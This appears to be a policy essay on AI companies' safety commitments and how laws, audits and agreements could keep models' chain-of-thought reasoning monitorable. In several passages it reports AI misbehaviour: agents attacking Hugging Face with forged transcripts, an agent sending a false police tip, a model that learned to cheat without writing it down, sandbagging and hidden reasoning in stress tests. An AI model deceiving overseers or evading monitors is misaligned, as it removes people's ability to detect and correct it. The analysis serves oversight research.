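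METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks by March 2025, so eight of the 20 signatories had missed a deadline that anyone could check. One of the 12, xAI, had published only a draft. The company promised a final version within three months and took about six.

The other parts of the commitments were harder to check. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its first safety document for it some weeks later. That August, 60 British lawmakers accused the company of breaking its Seoul promise to be open about its testing. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments. It had described the early version as experimental, and the two sides disagreed about what counts as a release, so Google could deny having broken the promise.

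Several frameworks also let a company relax its requirements if its rivals do. Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic's October 2024 policy had a similar clause in a footnote. Google DeepMind's framework describes some protections as recommendations for the whole industry, on the grounds that they do little good if only one company adopts them.

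Such clauses make a promise more believable, because few people would expect a company to keep an unconditional promise no matter how much it lost by doing so. In the model, the threat to follow a rival is part of *L* and helps to deter the rival from breaking the promise first. But each company judges for itself whether a rival has fallen short, so one company's lapse, or a rumour of one, could release several others from their promises.

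Anthropic has also changed its policy shortly before a requirement was due to apply. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models, which no longer required protection against certain sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard.

In February 2026, Anthropic made a larger change. Since 2023, its policy had committed it to pause training if its safety measures could not keep up with its models' abilities. The new version dropped that commitment and promised a delay only if the company's leaders both believed it was ahead in the AI race and considered the risk of catastrophe significant. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that it made little sense for the company to make such commitments alone while competitors moved ahead.

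Anthropic announced this openly, so it gained nothing from concealment. In the model, when *T* is zero, a company abandons a promise only if it expects to be no worse off after everyone has reacted. Anthropic's rivals had mostly not made an equally strict promise, so it had little cooperation to lose, and critics' disapproval evidently did not outweigh the disadvantages of keeping the pledge. The same logic applies to readable reasoning. If only one company still keeps its models' reasoning readable, it cannot punish its rivals by switching to opaque reasoning, because they have already switched.

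### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

The AI commitments are only a few years old, but other industries have regulated themselves for decades. The best-studied case is Responsible Care, which the American chemical industry's trade association created in 1989 after a few accidents had damaged the whole industry's reputation. The most damaging was in Bhopal, India, where a leak from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in 1984.

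Every member of the association had to adopt six codes with more than 100 practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing waste, for example, but did not specify by how much. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never done so over the codes.

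King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether self-regulation worked. US law required factories to report their emissions of toxic chemicals, so the researchers could follow 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those expected for its size and type of product.

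Companies that polluted more than others in the same line of business were more likely to be members of the programme, perhaps because they had more need of its good name. After joining, members improved no faster than non-members. They improved more slowly in the simpler statistical tests, but not once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies. There is therefore only weak evidence that the programme did harm, but stronger evidence that it failed to speed up its members' improvement.

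Total emissions, weighted by toxicity, still fell by nearly half over the period. Non-members improved at least as much as members, but an observer who looked only at members could easily have credited Responsible Care with their progress. AI companies may likewise make a promise and then improve on some measure for unrelated reasons.

The study has limits. Members may have reported their emissions more honestly, which would have made them look dirtier at the start, and the programme may have improved things the data didn't cover, such as preparation for accidents. Responsible Care also changed. In the Duke Chronicle's *fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative pointed to a new management system that had replaced the codes, and to a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. According to a federal report King cites in the Tuck School of Business'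 *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, his research with Lenox played a direct role in improving the programme.

Nuclear power is the contrasting case. American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Its inspectors visit members' plants and judge how well they are run. The institute is backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government agency that can close a reactor. King and Lenox recount that the institute twice passed its assessment of a plant to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

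The political scientist Joseph Rees studied the institute and judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. He based this on a detailed history of one industry and had no comparison group like the non-members in the chemical study. He also noted that there were few companies and that regulation limited competition between them, so a utility that spent more on safety did not lose customers to a less careful one. The leading AI developers are also few, but they compete fiercely, and no such agency backs a promise about readable reasoning.

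King and Lenox suggested that effective self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", people who can see what a company does but don't compete with it. Such outsiders shorten *T* and raise *p*, and their penalties increase *L*. The chemical study was possible only because the law already required factories to publish their emissions. Nobody could run a similar study of reasoning inside AI models, because developers do not have to publish anything comparable.

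### The employees' statement and Anthropic's delay

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement on AI systems that automate AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow such work. The signatories included Anthropic's Amodei, OpenAI's Pachocki and the chief scientist of Meta AI.

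The statement shows that people at the top of the industry are concerned, but it commits nobody to anything. Its reasoning is close to the model's, since it describes each company as under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI added in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

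In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), committing Anthropic to give outside evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's, so they could check whether it kept its safety promises. He left limits on the pace of progress to agreements among companies and then among governments. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. Embedded evaluators would make a broken promise harder to hide without making the consequences any worse.

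Then, on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of initial training for its next model by six weeks or more, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. No incident prompted the delay, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to projects that included alignment. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on better models.

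Anthropic's training delay is some evidence against the model's more pessimistic predictions. The company acted alone, without a law or an agreement requiring it, less than two weeks after its shares began trading. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

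Outside forecasters put the effect much lower. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, although it thought its model slightly underestimated the effect. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. The 14-day wait could matter more if it applied throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research. In that case, the group expects it to postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and of nearly all office work by about four weeks.

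If those estimates are roughly right, Anthropic also lost little of its lead by delaying training. Better security also benefits the company, since thieves who copied the weights could compete with it. Reassigning staff looks like a larger sacrifice, because they could have been building products.

Outsiders can't easily confirm the delay. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply reached the natural gap between training runs, and another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Anthropic also chose the length of the delay and can end it at any time. The episode shows that a company under pressure will sometimes give something up, but a delay of a few weeks is a much easier test than accepting a monitorability tax on every answer for years.

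Amodei has argued that good practices can spread through competition. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. He writes that once a few recruits have done so, the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. In the model, a practice that attracts staff or customers reduces *g*. But staff and customers have to be able to see the practice, and most companies show their customers only summaries of the reasoning.

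### Should one company hold back alone?

The blogger Scott Alexander started an argument about this in the autumn of 2026 with an essay against what he called SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". The essay was about halting AI development altogether, which costs a company far more than keeping its models' reasoning readable, but the incentives are similar.

According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander thinks a global pause would be best but probably will not happen. If the companies most worried about safety stop alone, the race continues and less careful companies build the most powerful systems. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's second choice, a pause that the most safety-minded companies arrange among themselves. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored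 by the AI company Mechanize, adds that a company needs a lead and some market power to take costly precautions. On this view, a company that gives up its lead can no longer pay for safety.

The strategy depends on the leading company using its lead to work on safety when the time comes. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, replied that this is in practice the same plan as a nationalist race, in which each side speeds up because it believes it is the good one. Several companies can reason this way at once, which leaves none of them with a lead to use for safety.

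Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, argued that Alexander had attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. A company could stop its capabilities work, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if its rivals didn't follow. It could define the pause to suit its own organisation, which is much easier than negotiating a common definition.

The model's invented figures illustrate when such a trial might be worthwhile. Suppose a company loses $20 million a month by keeping its reasoning readable alone, but would earn $10 million a month more if every company did so than if none did. In today's money, a six-month trial would cost it about $111 million, and having its rivals join at the end would be worth about $278 million. The trial therefore pays if the chance that they join is above 40%. If they never joined, keeping its reasoning readable indefinitely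 would cost the company about $667 million.

Irving also saw a practical difficulty with conditional promises. The company has to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals' behaviour meets the condition, and he doubts that companies tend to act on such evidence. The evidence would be especially poor for a promise to keep reasoning readable, because a company waiting for its rivals to follow would have to know how their unreleased models work.

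## Policy levers for keeping AI reasoning monitorable

Governments, auditors and companies can make broken promises about readable reasoning easier to detect or increase the consequences of breaking them, and researchers can make readable reasoning cheaper. Delaney and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, choose policies according to the size of the monitorability tax. A very large tax might need an international agreement, because a national rule could move the work abroad.

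The table lists the measures from weakest to strongest. The last column is a rough guide because nobody outside the companies has measured the tax for a leading model.

| Lever | What companies must do | Who checks | How cheating comes to light | Main cost | Tax it could withstand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published evaluations | Test each model and publish the results | Outside researchers | Others cannot reproduce the results, or staff speak up | Staff time and some loss of secrecy | Very small |
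| Agreement between companies | Stay within a shared limit | An auditor that all of them accept | Audits and whistleblowers | Lost efficiency and legal risk | Small |
| Domestic law | Report, or meet a minimum standard | A regulator or licensed auditors | Inspections, incident reports and whistleblowers | Lost efficiency, paperwork and perhaps sales lost to foreign rivals | Depends on the penalty |
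| International agreement | Meet the same standard in every country with leading developers | National regulators or joint inspectors | Inspections across borders | All of these, plus slow negotiation | Large, if countries can verify it |

### Publishing test results

Publishing test results takes little effort, and companies already do some of it. The industry's Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers report monitorability results with their models "as appropriate". OpenAI has promised to report them for its future leading reasoning models, but only as long as monitorability remains an important part of its safety strategy, so the reporting could stop when outsiders most need it.

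Davies and Bearman want developers to disclose more. Besides the four measures of the reasoning and its monitor, they ask developers to give qualified outsiders the raw chains of thought and the relevant facts about a model's architecture. Outsiders need the raw text to reproduce the other results. In their audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all three companies fully reported only one item, which was how much reading the reasoning helps a monitor.

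They let each developer choose its own test, partly because developers could train their models to do well on a fixed one, but this makes developers harder to compare. Publishing several measures together offers some protection against training to the test. If a developer's score for faithful reasoning improved while its monitor missed more misbehaviour, the mismatch would be visible in the published results.

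Publicity may not be enough to change a company's decision. OpenAI disclosed the fall in Astra's monitorability, drew heavy criticism and released the model anyway.

### Redwood Research's proposal

A week after Astra's release, Redwood Research asked companies, in *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), to disclose what they were developing as well as what they had released. The proposal covers every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including internal prototypes. A company can abandon a prototype much more easily than a finished product.

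Companies would first report the rough range of opaque serial depth across these models, using Google DeepMind's measure of the longest chain of unwritten computation. They would state it as a multiple of the depth of a model with public weights and publish how they calculated it. Pachocki said that Astra was within a factor of two of GPT-4, but readers couldn't convert that into a number because GPT-4's design is secret. Google DeepMind's method gives 4,490 steps for the smallest Gemma 3 model, so if a company used that method and reported three times that depth, readers could calculate that it meant about 13,500 steps.

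An outside evaluator would verify the report without seeing the design, by interviewing employees and giving them a way to come forward if the company had lied. This protects trade secrets and costs little, but it works only if employees can speak safely. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found whistleblower protections in most of the rules it examined, but not in New York's RAISE Act.

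Depth measures what a design permits, so Redwood suggests also testing how well models perform without written reasoning. If past models gained 0.8 points on such tests for every point they gained overall, a new design that raises the overall score by five points should raise the score without written reasoning by about four. If that score rises by nine instead, the design has probably moved reasoning out of the text. This comparison could help determine how much of Astra's decline came from greater general ability and how much from its architecture.

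Companies would also run stress tests. A tester gives the model an ordinary job and a harmful side task, then measures how often it completes the side task without a monitor noticing. The tester first asks the model to avoid detection, then improves the prompt, and finally trains the model to hide what it is doing, in case it has been deliberately doing badly on the test. Outside experts would see the unedited results and run their own experiments, perhaps every six months.

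Finally, each company would publish a policy on designs that allow much more latent reasoning. The policy would specify what evidence could show that such a design was still monitorable and how the company would weigh monitorability against performance. Redwood also wants companies to indicate how much of their research goes into these designs.

The proposal sets no limit on depth, so a company could follow it while its models became less readable every year. Depth also does not capture some hidden communication, because AI agents might share internal numbers with one another in ways that barely increase it. Redwood asks companies to describe such arrangements separately.

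Companies would have to give up some secrecy. According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic has suggested that it would generally seek to share with evaluators any facts about its architectures that are highly relevant to risk, but warns of "a high risk of inadvertent leaks".

### Auditors and how often they visit

The policy writer Dean Ball compared the public argument about Astra to people arguing online about a listed company's finances when nobody has audited its accounts. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, but the audits don't start until 2028. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

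Annual audits may be too infrequent to deter a company from breaking its promise when the monitorability tax is large. In the previous section's model, a company gains $20 million a month by secretly breaking a promise and loses $10 million a month after others find out. If it breaks the promise just after an annual audit, the next audit deters it only if the auditor has at least a 96% chance of catching the breach. With an audit every six months, 80% is enough, and with one every three months, 73%. The dollar figures are invented, but whatever the real figures are, more frequent audits would allow for less reliable auditors.

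Auditors also need access and independence, and rules meant to secure their independence could exclude the most experienced ones. *On exporting agency to Washington, DC* (ethanelasky, 2026) describes draft conditions for federally licensed auditors, which the writer heard about from people involved in writing a bill. Auditors would have to be for-profit organisations, could not hire people who had recently left a leading AI company, and could not take money from funders connected to one. The writer fears that these conditions could exclude METR and Apollo Research. This information is second-hand, and the drafts were unfinished.

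An auditor would also need to check that someone is monitoring the reasoning. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said that its current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But the monitor wasn't running, as Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable*.

### Agreements between rivals

Several OpenAI employees want the leading companies to agree on a shared limit. The companies could cap opaque serial depth or set a minimum score for a monitor, and pay one auditor to check them all. A cap would be easier to define, but it would not stop models from becoming less monitorable as they get better at predicting text. A minimum score would cover that problem too, although the companies would have to agree on the tests.

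Competition law makes such a deal risky. Rivals who agree not to use a cheaper technology are also agreeing to keep their costs up, and good intentions may not protect them. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding. The association argued that low bids led to dangerous work, but the court rejected the claim that competition itself was the problem.

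Two European cases suggest which agreements between competitors might be lawful. In 1999 the European Commission approved an agreement by manufacturers of nearly all washing machines sold in Europe to stop making the least efficient models. It concluded that lower electricity bills and less pollution justified the loss of some cheaper machines. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

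An agreement to keep reasoning readable looks more like the washing-machine case, since it would protect the public from harm instead of holding back a safeguard. But buyers of efficient washing machines got lower bills, while much of the benefit of readable reasoning goes to people who aren't customers. The companies would also have to limit competition no more than necessary, which would rule out, for example, exchanging information about prices or release dates.

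American companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a planned agreement. They can also make separate public promises, as they do now, though these are easier to abandon. If a government required the standard by law, the companies would not need an agreement.

### What the European code requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires developers that sign its safety chapter to give the EU's AI Office a report on each model that could pose systemic risks. These are risks large enough to affect the whole European market or public safety. The report must include information relevant to how well safeguards work, and the code gives the example of a chain of thought that has become less legible to people. The report must also summarise new architectures that greatly improve efficiency or capability, which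 could cover recurrent depth.

The code also calls for signatories to give independent evaluators free access to a released model's chains of thought, if it has any. Its list of emerging safeguards that a company might use includes methods for making that reasoning transparent.

None of these requirements sets a minimum level of legibility. A company that reported that its model's reasoning had become less legible would have met the reporting requirement. The public might never see the report, because companies need to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to assess or reduce risk. But the company must also explain why it considers the model's remaining risks acceptable. If its earlier explanation depended on reading the chain of thought, it would need another justification.

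Signing the EU's code of practice is voluntary, and Meta has refused. But the AI Act binds every company that sells general-purpose AI models in Europe, and those that don't sign must show another way that they comply. Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of $50 billion, the maximum is $1.5 billion. If keeping its models' reasoning monitorable cost that company $20 million a month, it would take more than six years to save that much by stopping. Fines of that size could support a strict rule on monitorability if the EU adopted one.

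### What American laws require

No American statute sets a minimum standard for written reasoning or limits latent reasoning. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest, though only indirectly.

California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents. These include cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Developers have 15 days to report an incident to the state, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, defines these incidents similarly and allows 72 hours.

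This reporting duty could discourage companies from keeping their models' reasoning readable. A company often discovers deception by reading what the model wrote, so one with an opaque model might find and report fewer incidents. Regulators would need to treat a low number of reports with suspicion unless the company could show that its monitor would have caught more incidents had they occurred.

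The other is SB 53's requirement that large developers publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover the risk that a model used inside the company circumvents oversight. If OpenAI added its monitoring pledge to its framework with a numerical limit, California could penalise it for exceeding that limit. But the company could amend the framework, as long as it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

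California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small compared with a large monitorability tax. A company avoiding a tax of $20 million a month would recover the penalty in a day and a half. New York's maximum for a first violation is also $1 million. These laws are better suited to exposing companies that break their commitments than to giving them a financial reason to keep them.

Federal proposals have become stricter over the year. A draft from June would have required developers to disclose how they monitor their systems, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). But its definition of a critical safety incident did not cover models that deceive their developers, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes. The FRONTIER Act included such deception in July, according to the Office of Rep.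 Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The act would also have displaced the California, New York and Illinois laws on transparency, audits and incident reports. *Congress moves at tech pace* objected that the act created a channel for confidential reports but did not protect employees who used it.

By early December, Congress had three serious bills to consider. Hashim and colleagues compare them and mention no provision on written or latent reasoning in any. None of the bills would override stronger state laws.

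| Bill | Who would test models | Power that could bear on monitorability |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Officials could require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight" and block a release |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | The government could block dangerous models, but there would be no binding federal safety standards |

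Officials could plausibly treat readable reasoning as part of human oversight under the SAFE AI Act, or perhaps make it a condition of approval under the MONITOR Act. Both options would depend on how the acts are interpreted, and most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months. Monitorability could change a lot in that time, since Astra was substantially less monitorable than a predecessor only months older.

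A more direct rule could put the burden of proof on the developer. Davies and Bearman describe a proposal by Shah and Dragan, of Google DeepMind, under which a company that moved away from written reasoning would have to show that its model was no harder to monitor. This would spare the regulator from deciding in advance which designs were dangerous, but it would require tests good enough to judge the company's evidence, and those tests are still immature.

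### Accountability, liability and government contracts

In *Suspicious Minds* (2026), the lawyers Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter argue that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability, and that AI must not become more capable at the expense of scrutiny. Their examples include the agents that attacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic agent that sent a false tip to a real police department.

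An agent that sent the false tip might have believed it, mistakenly thought it was in an exercise, or made the tip up to achieve some other goal. The message could be identical in each case, but the law often treats a mistake differently from a deliberate lie, and the company would need to fix a different problem. A chain of thought may be the best evidence of which explanation is correct, although it can be incomplete or misleading.

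*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should design AI agents to obey the law, and warns that agents will increasingly be able to do things that would be illegal if a person did them. Courts and regulators would find such a duty harder to enforce if they could see only an agent's actions, not its reasoning.

Courts could also encourage monitoring through liability. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people, which would give them a reason to pay for a good monitor. But written reasoning can also help a victim prove the case, so a company might prefer a model that doesn't write its reasoning down.

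New European product liability rules, which apply from 9 December 2026 and cover software, partly address this. A court must presume a product was defective if its maker fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to. A company can't disclose reasoning that its model never wrote down. But the court may also presume a defect if one is likely and technical complexity makes the claim excessively difficult to prove, so an opaque design could count against the company. The rules mainly cover injury and damage to private property or data, so they would not help a business that lost money because of a faulty AI agent.

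US credit law has similarly helped scorecards survive by requiring lenders to give reasons for refusals. A comparable rule for AI agents would have to require more than a plausible explanation, because a language model can write one that has little to do with how it acted.

Governments can also set conditions on the models they buy. Since 2025 the United States has required language models bought by federal agencies to meet standards of political neutrality. An agency could similarly require access to a model's raw reasoning and a minimum monitoring score. It would check the model during the purchase and could cancel the contract later if the model stops meeting these requirements. But if the contract earns the company $5 million a month, the company won't spend an extra $20 million a month to keep the reasoning in all its products readable. It might keep one readable model for the government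 and sell an opaque one to everyone else.

### International agreements

In November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand*, from the Prime Minister's Office, says Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use of AI. Readable reasoning would fit under the first three. The G20 includes the United States and China, where the leading developers are.

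A G20 declaration is not legally binding, so each country would still check its own companies. This arrangement might be enough to spread common tests and reporting rules. But if opaque reasoning were several times cheaper, each government would have a reason to ignore its own companies' use of it, and other governments would want inspections.

Inspections would be difficult. Redwood's method relies on employees feeling safe telling an outsider the truth, and they are less likely to feel safe when the outsider works for a foreign government. Countries could more easily check models with public weights, such as those from several Chinese companies, because anyone can examine their design. But that would reveal nothing about a company's unpublished models. Delaney and colleagues recommend that governments start developing ways to verify an agreement now, before they know whether they will need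 one.

### Making readable reasoning cheaper

All these measures become easier if monitorable reasoning requires less extra computation. Without regulating anyone, a government could fund research toward this, such as Anwar and colleagues' work on making short reasoning more informative.

Better training rewards may help too. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that badly specified rewards can make a model's reasoning harder to monitor, and began developing ways to reduce the damage. Companies have their own reasons to fix these rewards, which also teach models to do the wrong thing.

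Reading a model's internal activity could eventually make its written reasoning less important for monitoring. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey reported that Anthropic's monitors already use tools that translate this activity into text, though the company does not yet trust them as its main safeguard. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's interpretability team similarly warned, in a passage quoted by Henry, that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", such as long tasks carried out by agents.

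Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues compared ways of detecting properties of a model's reasoning on seven tasks. Probes that read the model's internal numbers did slightly better on average than language models that read the text, but so did a method that only counts words. The researchers caution that seven tasks are too few for a firm ranking.

Written reasoning is also useful after an accident because a company can store the text and read it months later. To examine internal numbers, it must have saved them or be able to run the model again. Henry notes that METR's investigators could not query the main model in the Hugging Face incident, and that OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. The investigators still had about 1,300 transcripts, but these needed checking because METR found successful small-scale forgeries in roughly 7% of those it evaluated.

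### Should rules defend written reasoning at all?

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI thinks it is a mistake to make readable reasoning a principle. In September 2026 he argued that chains of thought were always going to be too fragile to serve as a backstop for long-term safety, and that any strategy that depends on them will eventually fail. He considers past efforts to protect them worthwhile, but wants work on understanding models to go far beyond reading their chains of thought.

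Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that people should not break a useful tool early just because it will eventually fail, especially without a replacement. Achiam answered that the basis was unsound from the start. Shavit disagreed, saying researchers can measure how well the method works and judge how far to rely on it. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called written reasoning the best current tool for safety and interpretability, and said losing it would be a major tragedy.

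Another OpenAI employee, who writes under the name roon, predicted that within a year monitors based on a model's internal numbers would be at least as good as those that read its written reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt doubted it, and added that if they did prove better, it might be only because written reasoning had become worthless. Lindsey's assessment three months later partly supports Greenblatt's doubt, though most of the year remains.

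Achiam's objection is a good reason not to build a permanent safety system on written reasoning alone. It is much weaker against a rule that protects the text for a few years while researchers look for something better. Such a rule should end when reading the text adds little and the overall detection rate is high. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of misbehaviour with the text and 60% from actions alone. If those figures later become 92% and 90%, the rule can end because monitoring of actions has improved. If they become 65% and 63%, the text adds equally little, but the rule should stay because monitoring with the text has become much worse.

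A rule could also tie developers to today's technology. If it required models to reason in ordinary tokens, it might block a new design that was easier to understand. A commenter on the paper by Korbak and colleagues similarly said that commitments should include legitimate ways to change them as training methods evolve. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) suggests that a separate system might extract readable reasoning from a model that doesn't write any. A rule that set a standard for monitoring, whatever the design, would allow that.

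A temporary ban on opaque designs could also lead to a sudden jump in capabilities. Companies might keep studying the designs in private, then adopt many improvements at once when the ban ended or collapsed. That would leave less time to learn how to monitor the new models. Redwood's reports on prototypes and research spending would give at least some warning.

Tests of monitorability can also give false assurance. In an online discussion of *A concrete roadmap towards safety cases*, its author pointed out that common measures of monitorability can't detect reasoning hidden in a code, so a model that used one might still score well. Conversely, a model that gives poor explanations for harmless answers may score badly, yet still have to write down any plan complicated enough to cause a catastrophe.

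A legal minimum score for monitorability could make reasoning harder to monitor by giving companies a reason to train their models to pass. When OpenAI penalised a model for reasoning that its monitor flagged, the model learned to cheat without writing about it. A regulator would therefore need to forbid training against the monitor and keep some of its tests secret. It would also need access to training records to check compliance.
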